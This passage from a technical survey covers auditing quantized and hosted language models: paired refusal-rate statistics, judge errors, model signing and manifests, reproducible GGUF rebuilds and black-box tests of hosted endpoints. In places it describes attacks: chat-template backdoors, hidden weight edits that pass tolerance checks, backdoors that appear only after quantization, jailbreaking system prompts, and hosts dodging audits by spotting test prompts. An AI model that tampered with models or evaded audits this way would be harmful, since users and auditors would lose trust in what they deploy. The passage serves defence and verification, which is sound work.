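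The *exact McNemar test* uses only the 42 prompts whose label changed. If the conversion favored neither direction, each change would be like a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 is

$$p=2\sum_{k=30}^{42}\binom{42}{k}\frac{1}{2^{42}}\approx 0.008$$

This p-value is well below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the copy differs from its original. Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided test, which detects only losses and would halve the p-value. A two-sided test suits refusals better, because a copy that refuses more has also changed.

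The size of the shift is less certain. With $b=30$, $c=12$ and $N=400$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

The 90% interval is $4.5\pm1.645\times1.6$, or 1.9 to 7.1 points. Kaya counts two versions as *equivalent* only if this whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The upper end is above 5, so the test does not show that the copy is equivalent to the original.

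Someone who treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts, instead of pairing the results by prompt, would get a standard error of 2.7 points and a p-value of 0.09, and would miss the difference.

Suppose the 8-bit copy fulfils 17 prompts that the original does not, and the original fulfils 15 that the copy does not. The churn is 8.0%, but the shift is 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.8. Much of the 4-bit copy's churn is then probably noise, though its shift stands out from the 8-bit copy's. The table shows the same contrast in real measurements from Kübler and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions.

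| Change | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same setup, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Older type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| FP8 copy | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| FP8 KV cache | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

The FP8 copy and the FP8 cache flipped almost the same share of scores, but only the cache made the model measurably worse. A rule that rejects any copy with more than 5% churn would have rejected both. A tester therefore has to count changes in both directions. The ConditionalFlip measure in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* counts only lost refusals.

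The FP8 cache's loss is statistically clear but well within 5 points, so a model can differ from its original and still be equivalent by this standard. A small test can also fail to establish either a difference or equivalence. If 7 of 100 prompts change one way and 3 the other, the p-value is 0.34 and the interval runs from −1.2 to 9.2 points, which includes both zero and differences larger than 5 points.

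The chosen 5-point margin may be too wide for a model that rarely complies with harmful requests. If the compliance rate rose from 2% to 5% after conversion, the converted copy would give more than twice as many harmful replies and could still pass.

### How many prompts a small shift needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of paired prompts needed to detect a shift $\delta$:

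$$N^\star=\left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values add up to 2.80. The variance $\sigma_D^2$ is the churn minus $\delta^2$, both written as fractions. For a 2-point shift with 10.5% churn,

$$N^\star=\frac{2.80^2\times(0.105-0.02^2)}{0.02^2}\approx 2{,}050$$

Detecting a 2-point shift takes about 580 prompts at 3% churn and about 3,500 at 18%. With 400 prompts and 10.5% churn, a tester can reliably detect a shift of about 4.5 points or more, and the shift in the invented example is barely large enough. HarmBench has 400 requests and AdvBench 520, too few to detect a 2-point shift at that level of churn. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 2,250 prompts, even if the true shift were zero.

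Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating sample size. Three of five common formulas and calculators give the sample size for one of two separate groups. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the two models' scores, to correct for pairing, gives only about half the required number of prompts. In Kotawala's example, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

The formula also assumes independent prompts. If a test set contains 100 requests in four wordings each, its 400 prompts probably hold less information than 400 separate requests. Kaya therefore calculated intervals for SORRY-Bench by resampling questions together with all their rewordings.

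A tester can save time by dropping prompts whose responses are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with mild sampling on a large knowledge test and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. The same selection could work for refusals. However, the remaining prompts would exaggerate the change that ordinary users see, and the tester would miss any prompt that the original always refused but the converted copy answers.

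### Errors in the labels

If a judge catches 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, a true shift of 4.5 points appears as about 3.1, which is too small but in the right direction. Errors that affect one version more than the other are worse, because they can show a shift where there is none. If both versions give harmful replies to 20% of requests, but the judge catches 70% of the original's and 85% of the copy's, the measured rates are 14% and 17%, ignoring false flags. The copy then appears 3 points worse even though the true rates are equal.

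Kadadekar found that quantization can cause this kind of error by changing how a model words its refusals. A second judge is an inexpensive check. Kadadekar's relabelling with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $25. The two judges agreed on 91% of replies to plain harmful requests, 86% of replies to jailbreaks and 74% of answers to questions that invite common falsehoods. But two judges can make the same mistakes, so some human labels are still necessary.

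Kaya spent the human effort mainly on the pairs that decide the result:

- every pair in which the judge had labelled the two replies differently;
- 25 random pairs in which it had called both replies harmful;
- 25 random pairs in which it had called neither harmful.

Kaya weighted each sampled pair by the number of prompts it represented, so a single label could shift the estimate substantially. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge found no harm in a group of 393 prompts, and each labelled pair from that group represented about 16 prompts. Finding one harmful reply that the judge had missed there moves the estimated rate by 2.8 points, which helps explain why Kaya's interval for the human-labelled shift ran from 6 to 33 points. Labelling more pairs from that group would narrow the interval.

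Raw agreement between judge and human can also be misleading, because two labellers who both say "not harmful" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kaya's judge agreed with the human labels on 90% of Qwen3-4B's replies, but kappa was only 0.52.

A model may open with a warning and then help, so a short token limit can cut off the help. In Kaya's tests, the judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies that hit the 128-token limit and on 12.9% of those that ended before it. When Kaya tripled the limit on 150 prompts per model, Llama's shift stayed at −10.7 points, while Qwen2.5-3B's went from +4.0 to +6.0. Truncation therefore did not create these shifts, but it can affect their size. If letting every reply finish is impractical, the tester can report the share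 cut off and repeat part of the test with a higher limit.

### When there are several tests

A tester who runs 20 independent tests on copies that haven't changed has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. The *Holm correction* makes such false positives less likely by using stricter thresholds. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

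Suppose the harmful prompts in the invented example give a p-value of 0.008, the borderline ones 0.03 and the harmless ones 0.40. The first result is significant because 0.008 is below 0.0167, but the second is not because 0.03 is above 0.025. The same thing happened in Kaya's tests, where an 8-bit GGUF copy of Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled 2.8 points fewer jailbreak requests than its original. The p-value was 0.027 before correction and 0.11 after.

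A tester can also combine several test sets into one result. Kübler and colleagues pool the changed labels from all sets, which works best when a loss is spread across them. They also test whether the worst single loss is larger than chance would produce, which works best when only one set is affected. For one 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21, while the worst-loss test gave 0.014. Pooling makes sense for several sets of harmful requests, but harmful and harmless prompts should stay separate, because a copy that complies with everything would do worse on the harmful prompts and better on the harmless ones.

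### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Anyone checking dozens of copies may want a quicker way to decide which ones need the full test. Kadadekar's *Refusal Template Stability Index* (RTSI) measures how much the wording of refusals has changed. The table shows its four features and how each changed in the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B.

| Feature | What it measures | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
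| Dominant-prefix share | share of refusals with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | different openings per refusal | +0.405 |
| Prefix entropy | how evenly refusals are spread over the openings | +0.319 |
| Refusal length | average number of tokens | +67.9 |

The index scales the size of each change, $|\Delta f_i|$, to run from 0 for the smallest change among the copies in the study to 1 for the largest. It then takes a weighted sum:

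$$\text{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i\,\frac{|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}{\max|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}$$

Each weight $w_i$ is proportional to how strongly feature $i$ correlates with the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or above means high risk. The Llama copy scores 0.43.

Kadadekar scored 45 copies and rated 23 of them low-risk. The other 22 included all ten copies whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 points with little or no loss of quality. But Kadadekar had fitted the score's weights and chosen its cutoffs on the same 45 copies. Refitting the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and cutoffs stayed fixed, and other copies of the same model remained in the data. Detecting all ten copies is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

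Testing the unique-prefix rate alone identified nine of the ten copies, so most of the signal may come from that one feature. Oddly, testing the change in refusal rate identified only eight, even though the ten copies qualified because they refused less often. That comparison must have used a different measure of refusal.

The index needs recalibrating because its scale depends on the copies in the study. If a new copy doubled the largest change in refusal length, every other copy's length score would fall by about half, and a borderline copy could drop into the low-risk group. Kadadekar calls for new weights and ranges when the judge comes from another model family, when models have 13 billion parameters or more, and when prompts are in other languages or span several turns.

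A model that never refuses is harder to assess because it has no refusals to measure. When Kadadekar applied the index to published jailbreak replies from two unrelated models, one had no refusals and the formula returned 0, which means low risk. Kadadekar treated this result as insufficient data. Anyone using the index should check the number of refusals first.

Using the index also saves only a modest amount of computing time. The tester skips the judging, which took about 15 GPU-hours in Kadadekar's audit, but still has to generate replies to harmful prompts, which took about 35. Kadadekar presents the index as a way to pick copies for direct testing, and a low score doesn't show that a copy is safe.

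### What developers and official guidance say about the deployed version

Some developers have tested their models in the form they deploy. The Beam report compares refusals in the model's 16-bit and FP8 versions, and OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss in the 4-bit format it released. Neither test covers copies that other people make later.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires the methods used to draw out a model's abilities to match its expected use. One could interpret these provisions as a reason to test the quantized version that a company serves, but their wording is general. The chapter applies only to developers of models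 with systemic risk, so it is a poor fit for a volunteer who publishes a 4-bit copy of a small model.

Official testing guidance is more specific about technical faults. In the United States, NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026. The draft observed that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its guidance warns that quantization, engine bugs, wrong chat templates and provider changes can all degrade a model in ways that average scores may not reveal. It tells testers to record the model version, provider, prompt template and settings, and to check automated judges against human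 labels.

The network is mainly concerned that a tester might unknowingly evaluate a degraded copy and underestimate the model. Its document mostly covers tests of ability and explicitly excludes refusal testing. To detect degradation, it recommends running a small exploratory set, for example two to five items, and comparing these early results with the developer's published scores. A set that small could expose a model that produces gibberish, but it could not detect a shift in refusals like the one in the invented example.

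## Signing model files and rebuilding them to check

A refusal test applies to one file, and different publishers' copies of the same model at the same quantization setting almost never match byte for byte. Anyone relying on a published test therefore has to check that they have the tested file. A digital signature can identify a file and its publisher. Checking that a quantized copy comes from the developer's weights takes more work, because someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

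### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short number, its *hash*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of the text "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a download with the expected hash is almost certainly the expected file.

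A hash posted next to a download offers little protection against an attacker, who could replace both. To solve this, the publisher can use a private key to add a *digital signature* to the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

Most models consist of several files. If the publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still be valid. The publisher therefore lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest* and signs the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this approach. It adds that separate hashes let software process large files in parallel and let users check only the files they need.

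### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this idea into a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to modify or repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes its three layers:

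1. The manifest gives the path and hash of every file.
2. An envelope holds the manifest together with its signature.
3. A bundle adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

Publishers can sign with their own keys and certificates, or sign without a permanent key through Sigstore, a public signing service. To use Sigstore, a publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that ties the signature to that account. The certificate soon expires, but users can still verify the signature afterward. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a company can monitor this log for models that a rogue insider has signed under the company's name.

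To check a download, the user gives the verification program the model folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The program confirms that this signer produced the signature, then hashes every file in the folder and compares the results with the manifest. In Red Hat's example, IBM's Granite 3.2 2B passed the check, then failed it after the tester deleted the model's configuration file.

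A valid signature means little to a user who doesn't know who should have signed the model, because anyone can alter a model and sign it under their own name.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of its examples is a catalog page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on this model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA got them from Meta unchanged.

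IBM provides signatures for its Granite models and labels the feature experimental. Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's account. The signature makes it harder to pass off someone else's model as Meta's, but it can't reveal changes made before the upload. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication.

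Fewer organisations check signatures automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that checking models as servers download them is still a manual step. KServe, a widely used serving platform, fetches a model from a storage bucket or Hugging Face and starts serving it without checking it. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check, which KServe's developers are still reviewing.

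Hashing a model's files adds almost no time if the software does it while they download. For a 140 GB model, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, this added less than 0.1% to a download of about 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes. These figures exclude checking the signature itself, which takes the same time whatever the model's size.

Kliukovkin's design also deals with two ways around a signature check. An attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature, so the server must refuse to start without one. The attacker could also substitute an older model with a valid signature from the same developer. That model would pass the check even if the developer had replaced it because its refusals were weak. To prevent this, the server must also check the model's name and version, or accept only one specific hash.

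### What signatures leave open about a copy

Quantization produces a new file with a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. CoSAI and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) both say a model needs a new signature after every such change. For most GGUF files, a third party would have to provide that signature.

Liu and Tsai explain that this isn't enough, because a signature on the copy proves who made it but not that they made it faithfully. Someone could quantize a different model, or alter the weights along the way, and the signature on the result would still be valid. CoSAI separates a claim about a file's hash from a *provenance claim*, in which the signer declares the inputs and process used to make the file. A signed provenance claim makes the signer accountable for lying, but users still need a way to detect the lie.

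Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format for such claims. It links signed records of the training data, the weights, the quantization, the deployment and each reply. In the first version, the quantization record contains:

- the hashes of the original weights and the quantized file;
- the quantization method;
- the name and hash of the quantization program;
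- the largest error and the mean squared error in each layer.

The draft recommends rejecting copies whose errors exceed a set limit. Sharif submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and a second version followed in August. It is an individual submission, not an IETF standard, and is labeled "work in progress".

The record would at least link a copy to a named source. But its error limits restrict only the size of rounding errors, and Kaya's experiments showed that errors of equal size can shift refusals in opposite directions. The quantization would also be hard to repeat from this record. Liu and Tsai point out that the hash identifies the program but doesn't include instructions for building an equivalent one on another computer. The draft doesn't require a record of the importance matrix either.

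### The census of 198 repositories

Independent rebuilding is well established for ordinary software. In continuous tests by the Reproducible Builds project, over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system are identical when recompiled. Liu and Tsai asked how many popular GGUF files would allow the same check, which they call *re-derivation*.

They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each one, they read the header of a representative file and searched the model card, the description that accompanies a model. They looked for the full-precision weights, any importance matrix used, the version of the quantization software, and the *build environment*, which includes the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings.

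| What the repository provides | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any importance matrix, including weights held in the base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| A record of the build environment | 0 |
| Everything needed to rebuild the file from the record | 0 |

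The zero is partly due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a publisher could record it only on the model card. One card gave a few build options, but no card named the compiler or processor type.

A checker can sometimes rebuild a file without a record by guessing the settings until the bytes match. Liu and Tsai did this for three of the 198 representative files, and nobody has measured how many more would match. For 44 of the files, including many in the simpler 8-bit format, they had not established that the build environment matters. The census shows that publishers don't disclose enough for a routine check, but it doesn't estimate how many files are faithful.

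### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories in the census, all from one publisher who provides the full-precision GGUF, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. For each model, they repeated the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 quantization and compared the results with the published files, tensor by tensor. These are the results on an x86 computer, the type found in most servers.

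| Published file | Tensors matched using the card | Tensors matched with the right tensor types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | 339 |
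| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 |

When rebuilt using only the information on the card, one of the eight files matched completely. Adding two missing inputs raised the total to seven. One was the publisher's own mixture of tensor types, which anyone can read from the published file. The other was a compiler setting, which was correct by default in the x86 builds but not on an Apple M4 computer. On the M4, the smallest model's Q4_K_M file matched in only 193 of 335 tensors, even with the right types. Changing the setting made all 335 match.

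The M4 reproduced five of the eight files. In two of the Q8_0 files, one tensor differed because the two processors stored blocks of zeros with different codes. The decoded weights were identical, but the files still fail an exact comparison.

The 7B model's Q4_K_M file didn't match on either computer. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts its quantization code to the processor of the machine it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. Such a file may be impossible to verify if the publisher no longer knows which machine and compiler produced it.

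Seven out of eight is a best case, because this publisher discloses more than most. The pattern also extends beyond Qwen. Rebuilding the same publisher's Q4_K_M file of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B from the card matched 263 of 363 tensors, and rebuilding it with the right types matched all 363.

### How a compiler setting changes the weights

The setting controls how a processor calculates $a\times b+c$. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both in one step and round once. The one-step version is called *contraction* in compiler terminology. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates $1.23\times1.23-1.51$. The exact product is 1.5129. If the computer rounds the product to 1.51 before subtracting, the answer is 0. With contraction, the answer is 0.0029.

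If two scales are nearly tied in llama.cpp's scale search, a small rounding difference can change which one the search selects, and the block then gets different codes.

Liu and Tsai confirmed the effect, which a llama.cpp contributor had already reported, by quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B on the M4 and the x86 computer. With default settings, the two computers produced different files for three of the four quantization types. The exception was Q8_0, which involves no scale search. With contraction off, the files matched for all four types. Perplexity was 10.750 without contraction and 10.744 with it, a difference within the margin of error.

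Contraction changed only 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, and most of those changes were small. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, so contraction probably has little effect on refusals, although Liu and Tsai didn't test that. A proposed change to llama.cpp would turn contraction off in the quantization code by default, but it was still under review in September 2026.

### Why the check needs an exact match

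The effect on verification is much larger, because a mismatch doesn't prove tampering if two honest rebuilds can differ. A checker could allow small differences, but someone could then hide changes within that allowance.

Liu and Tsai moved randomly chosen weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B to a neighbouring value to measure how many changes could go undetected. A checker who knew which two build environments to compare could detect changes to as few as 0.02% of a tensor's weights. A checker who had to allow for every environment in the study could reliably detect only changes to 0.2% or more of the model's weights. Just under that limit, about two million changed weights would look like ordinary variation.

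Carefully chosen changes were harder to detect. In two of three trials, Liu and Tsai altered the model's next word with edits that stayed within the allowance. Sharif's error limits have the same weakness, because a few well-chosen changes could alter what a model writes without producing an unusual error in any layer. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend comparing exact bytes, which would reveal even one changed weight. This requires the publisher to use reproducible settings and record them.

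### The proposed manifest

Under Liu and Tsai's proposal, whoever quantizes a model signs a manifest of everything that went into the file.

| Entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full-precision weights | identifies the source |
| Type of every tensor | a preset name can stand for different mixtures |
| Hash of the importance matrix | recomputing the matrix gives slightly different values |
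| llama.cpp release and build settings | they can change the stored weights |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | they affect what the model receives |

The publisher also has to release the importance matrix, since nobody can recover it from a hash. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and post their results to a public log that nobody can edit. Users can then check the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves. One honest rebuilder can expose a file that doesn't match its manifest.

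The full-precision weights in the manifest are usually the publisher's own conversion to GGUF, so someone needs to check that step too. For one repository, Liu and Tsai converted Qwen's original release of Qwen2.5-1.5B and got exactly the 16-bit GGUF that the publisher had used.

Most of the necessary tools already exist. The program ggufpacker records quantization inputs and checks that different machines produce the same file. The main obstacle is getting publishers to record and release the inputs. Liu and Tsai tested only quantization with llama.cpp on CPUs. GPTQ and AWQ usually run on GPUs, where repeating the process may not produce an identical file.

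### Checking only a sample

A cheaper option would be to rebuild a random sample of the file. Suppose a file has $N$ units, such as super-blocks of 256 weights, and someone has altered $m$ of them. If a checker rebuilds $k$ units at random, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

$$P=1-\binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\;\ge\;1-e^{-km/N}$$

With 1,000 altered units in a million, 3,000 checks give $1-e^{-3}$, or about 95%. Fewer alterations are much harder to find.

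| Altered units in a million | Chance that 3,000 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | about 260,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

Sampling detects widespread changes well but would probably miss a small targeted edit. Sampling may also save little downloading, because a checker needs the original weights to rebuild the sampled units. If the manifest contains only a single hash for those weights, the checker has to download all of them, about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, to verify the hash. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer a full rebuild wherever an exact match is possible.

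### Why the manifest must cover the chat template

A faulty chat template can weaken a model's refusals even if its weights match the original. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign only some of a model's files and leave out templates and metadata, which other people then edit freely. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would expose such edits.

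A hash of a whole GGUF file covers the template stored inside it, but a rebuild check might not. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because llama.cpp's quantizer writes the local path of the importance matrix into the metadata, and that path differs between computers. A comparison like theirs would miss an edited template, so the checker has to either compare the template separately or remove the local paths and then compare everything.

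There are too many model files to inspect by hand. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates. They showed that an altered template can change a model's behavior without changing its weights and still pass the site's automated security scans.

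Templates should be easier to compare automatically because there are relatively few of them. Software could check each file's template against the developer's and flag any difference for review. Some differences would be harmless, since some publishers correct mistakes in the developer's template, as Unsloth did for Phi-4. The comparison also helps only if the engine uses the template in the file, which it did not do in the Gemma 4 case described earlier.

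### What a matching rebuild cannot show

A matching rebuild shows that the declared inputs produce the copy, but those inputs could be harmful. If someone planted a behavior that appears only after quantization, a correct rebuild will reproduce it, so countering that behavior takes a defense such as ReQOR. Similarly, the manifest identifies the importance matrix but doesn't show whether its maker chose the calibration text to weaken refusals.

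A faithful copy made without bad intent can still fail to work, as happened in Patodiya's rebuilds, or refuse less often than the original, so it needs its own refusal test. CoSAI also notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

A signature can link that test to the file that was tested. CoSAI's framework lets anyone sign a claim about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score. A tester could sign a refusal rate together with the file's hash, the chat template, the engine and its settings. A user with the same file could then confirm that the result applies to it, but would still have to decide whether to trust the tester. Customers of a hosted service can't check this, because they never receive the file.

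## Checking a hosted model from outside

A customer of a hosted model sees only the text of its replies, so they cannot verify the model by comparing hashes or rebuilding it. Any single reply can look normal even if the host has quantized the weights, substituted a cheaper model or misconfigured the software.

In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts on a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI openly sells heavily compressed models. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's setting for reasoning effort, and its score rose to 93.3% after a fix. A customer could tell from the original scores that both hosts had a problem, but not what caused it.

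### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a *two-sample test*. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the host and from the reference weights, then asks whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. If $k$ is that count, $p$ and $p'$ are reference replies to a prompt, and $q$ and $q'$ are the host's replies, the distance between the two sets is

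$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb E\,k(p,p')+\mathbb E\,k(q,q')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(p,q)$$

Suppose the reference model writes "the old house" and "the old barn", and the host's model writes "a small house" and "a small barn". The two replies from each model match in two word positions, but a reference reply and a host reply match in only 0.5 positions on average. The distance is $2+2-2\times0.5=3$. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time.

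In simulations with 25 prompts, about 10 replies per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (Power is the probability of detecting a real difference, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in word choice.)

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each one company's service for one model. Nine companies offered them, for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints, about a third, differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. They were all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass may not mean unquantized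 weights. (Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers shared no results with any host before publication.)

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test much weaker against quantization. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is roughly the false-alarm rate at the usual setting. They also measured large distances between instances of the same model, even at a reputable host, and attributed them to differences between inference engines. The test may therefore flag an honest host.

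### Ranking one reply among a hundred

Model equality testing sends each prompt several times, and a dishonest host could spot the unusual requests and answer them with the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once:

1. Send the host an ordinary-looking prompt and keep its reply.
2. Generate many replies to the same prompt, typically 100, with a trusted local copy of the model.
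3. Score every reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank, where the most probable token has rank 1.
4. Record the share of local replies that score lower than the host's reply, breaking ties at random.
5. Repeat for many prompts and test whether the shares spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the host runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to have any rank among the local replies. If the host's copy chooses unlikely tokens more often, the shares cluster near 1.

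At a 5% significance level, this test was more likely than model equality testing to detect a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, including when the host used the copy for only some requests. It was also better at detecting a hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model. However, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test did not reliably detect 8-bit copies.

### One-word answers

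Language models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 strongly favour certain numbers, which differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026) uses these preferences as a fingerprint in *One Token Is Enough*. He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models and compared how often each answer came up.

With the cut-off set so that wrong rejections and wrong acceptances are equally common, the rate of each was 7.3% with about 600 answers (all 40 combinations of question and language) and 10.6% with about 120. The impostors in these trials were other models, so the rates don't measure how well the fingerprint detects a quantized copy of the right one. The wrong-rejection rate was measured by comparing two halves of one model's answers, which leaves out most differences between hosts. When Bruckner compared the same model at two hosts, 10 of 34 pairs differed as much as different models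 do. Either those hosts had changed the model, or the fingerprint is sensitive to ordinary differences in serving.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn the same idea into a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The tester sends 250 requests spread over five multiple-choice questions and compares the answers with stored ones from a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own. The method therefore works for closed models too. Each question gives a p-value $p_j$, and the test combines the $J$ p-values. In the equal-weight form,

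$$T=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tan\big[(0.5-p_j)\pi\big],\qquad p\approx\frac12-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

If five questions give p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is 0.005, so one revealing question is enough to produce a low combined value. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. Reported detection rates were high across 240 pairings of 16 models in which one model fully replaced another. But for some models, even a small change in settings made an endpoint fail the audit.

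A relay can also substitute another model for only some requests. Miao and colleagues recovered the share of substituted requests in simulations, assuming it was the same for every kind of request. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) also aims to estimate this share. A host that recognises test questions could defeat both estimates by answering those questions with the real model.

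### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to ignore such differences and detect only replies from another model. The tester needs the claimed model's weights but only text from the host:

1. Score each reply by how surprising it is under the claimed model, compared with what that model would expect of its own text:
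$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$
Here $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of token $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are its expected value and variance.
2. Recompute the scores at many temperatures and keep the one that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes shifts that affect all the replies together.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold based on local runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

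For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold is 7 out of 200, so at least 8 replies must stand out to exceed it. If a host replaces 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute.

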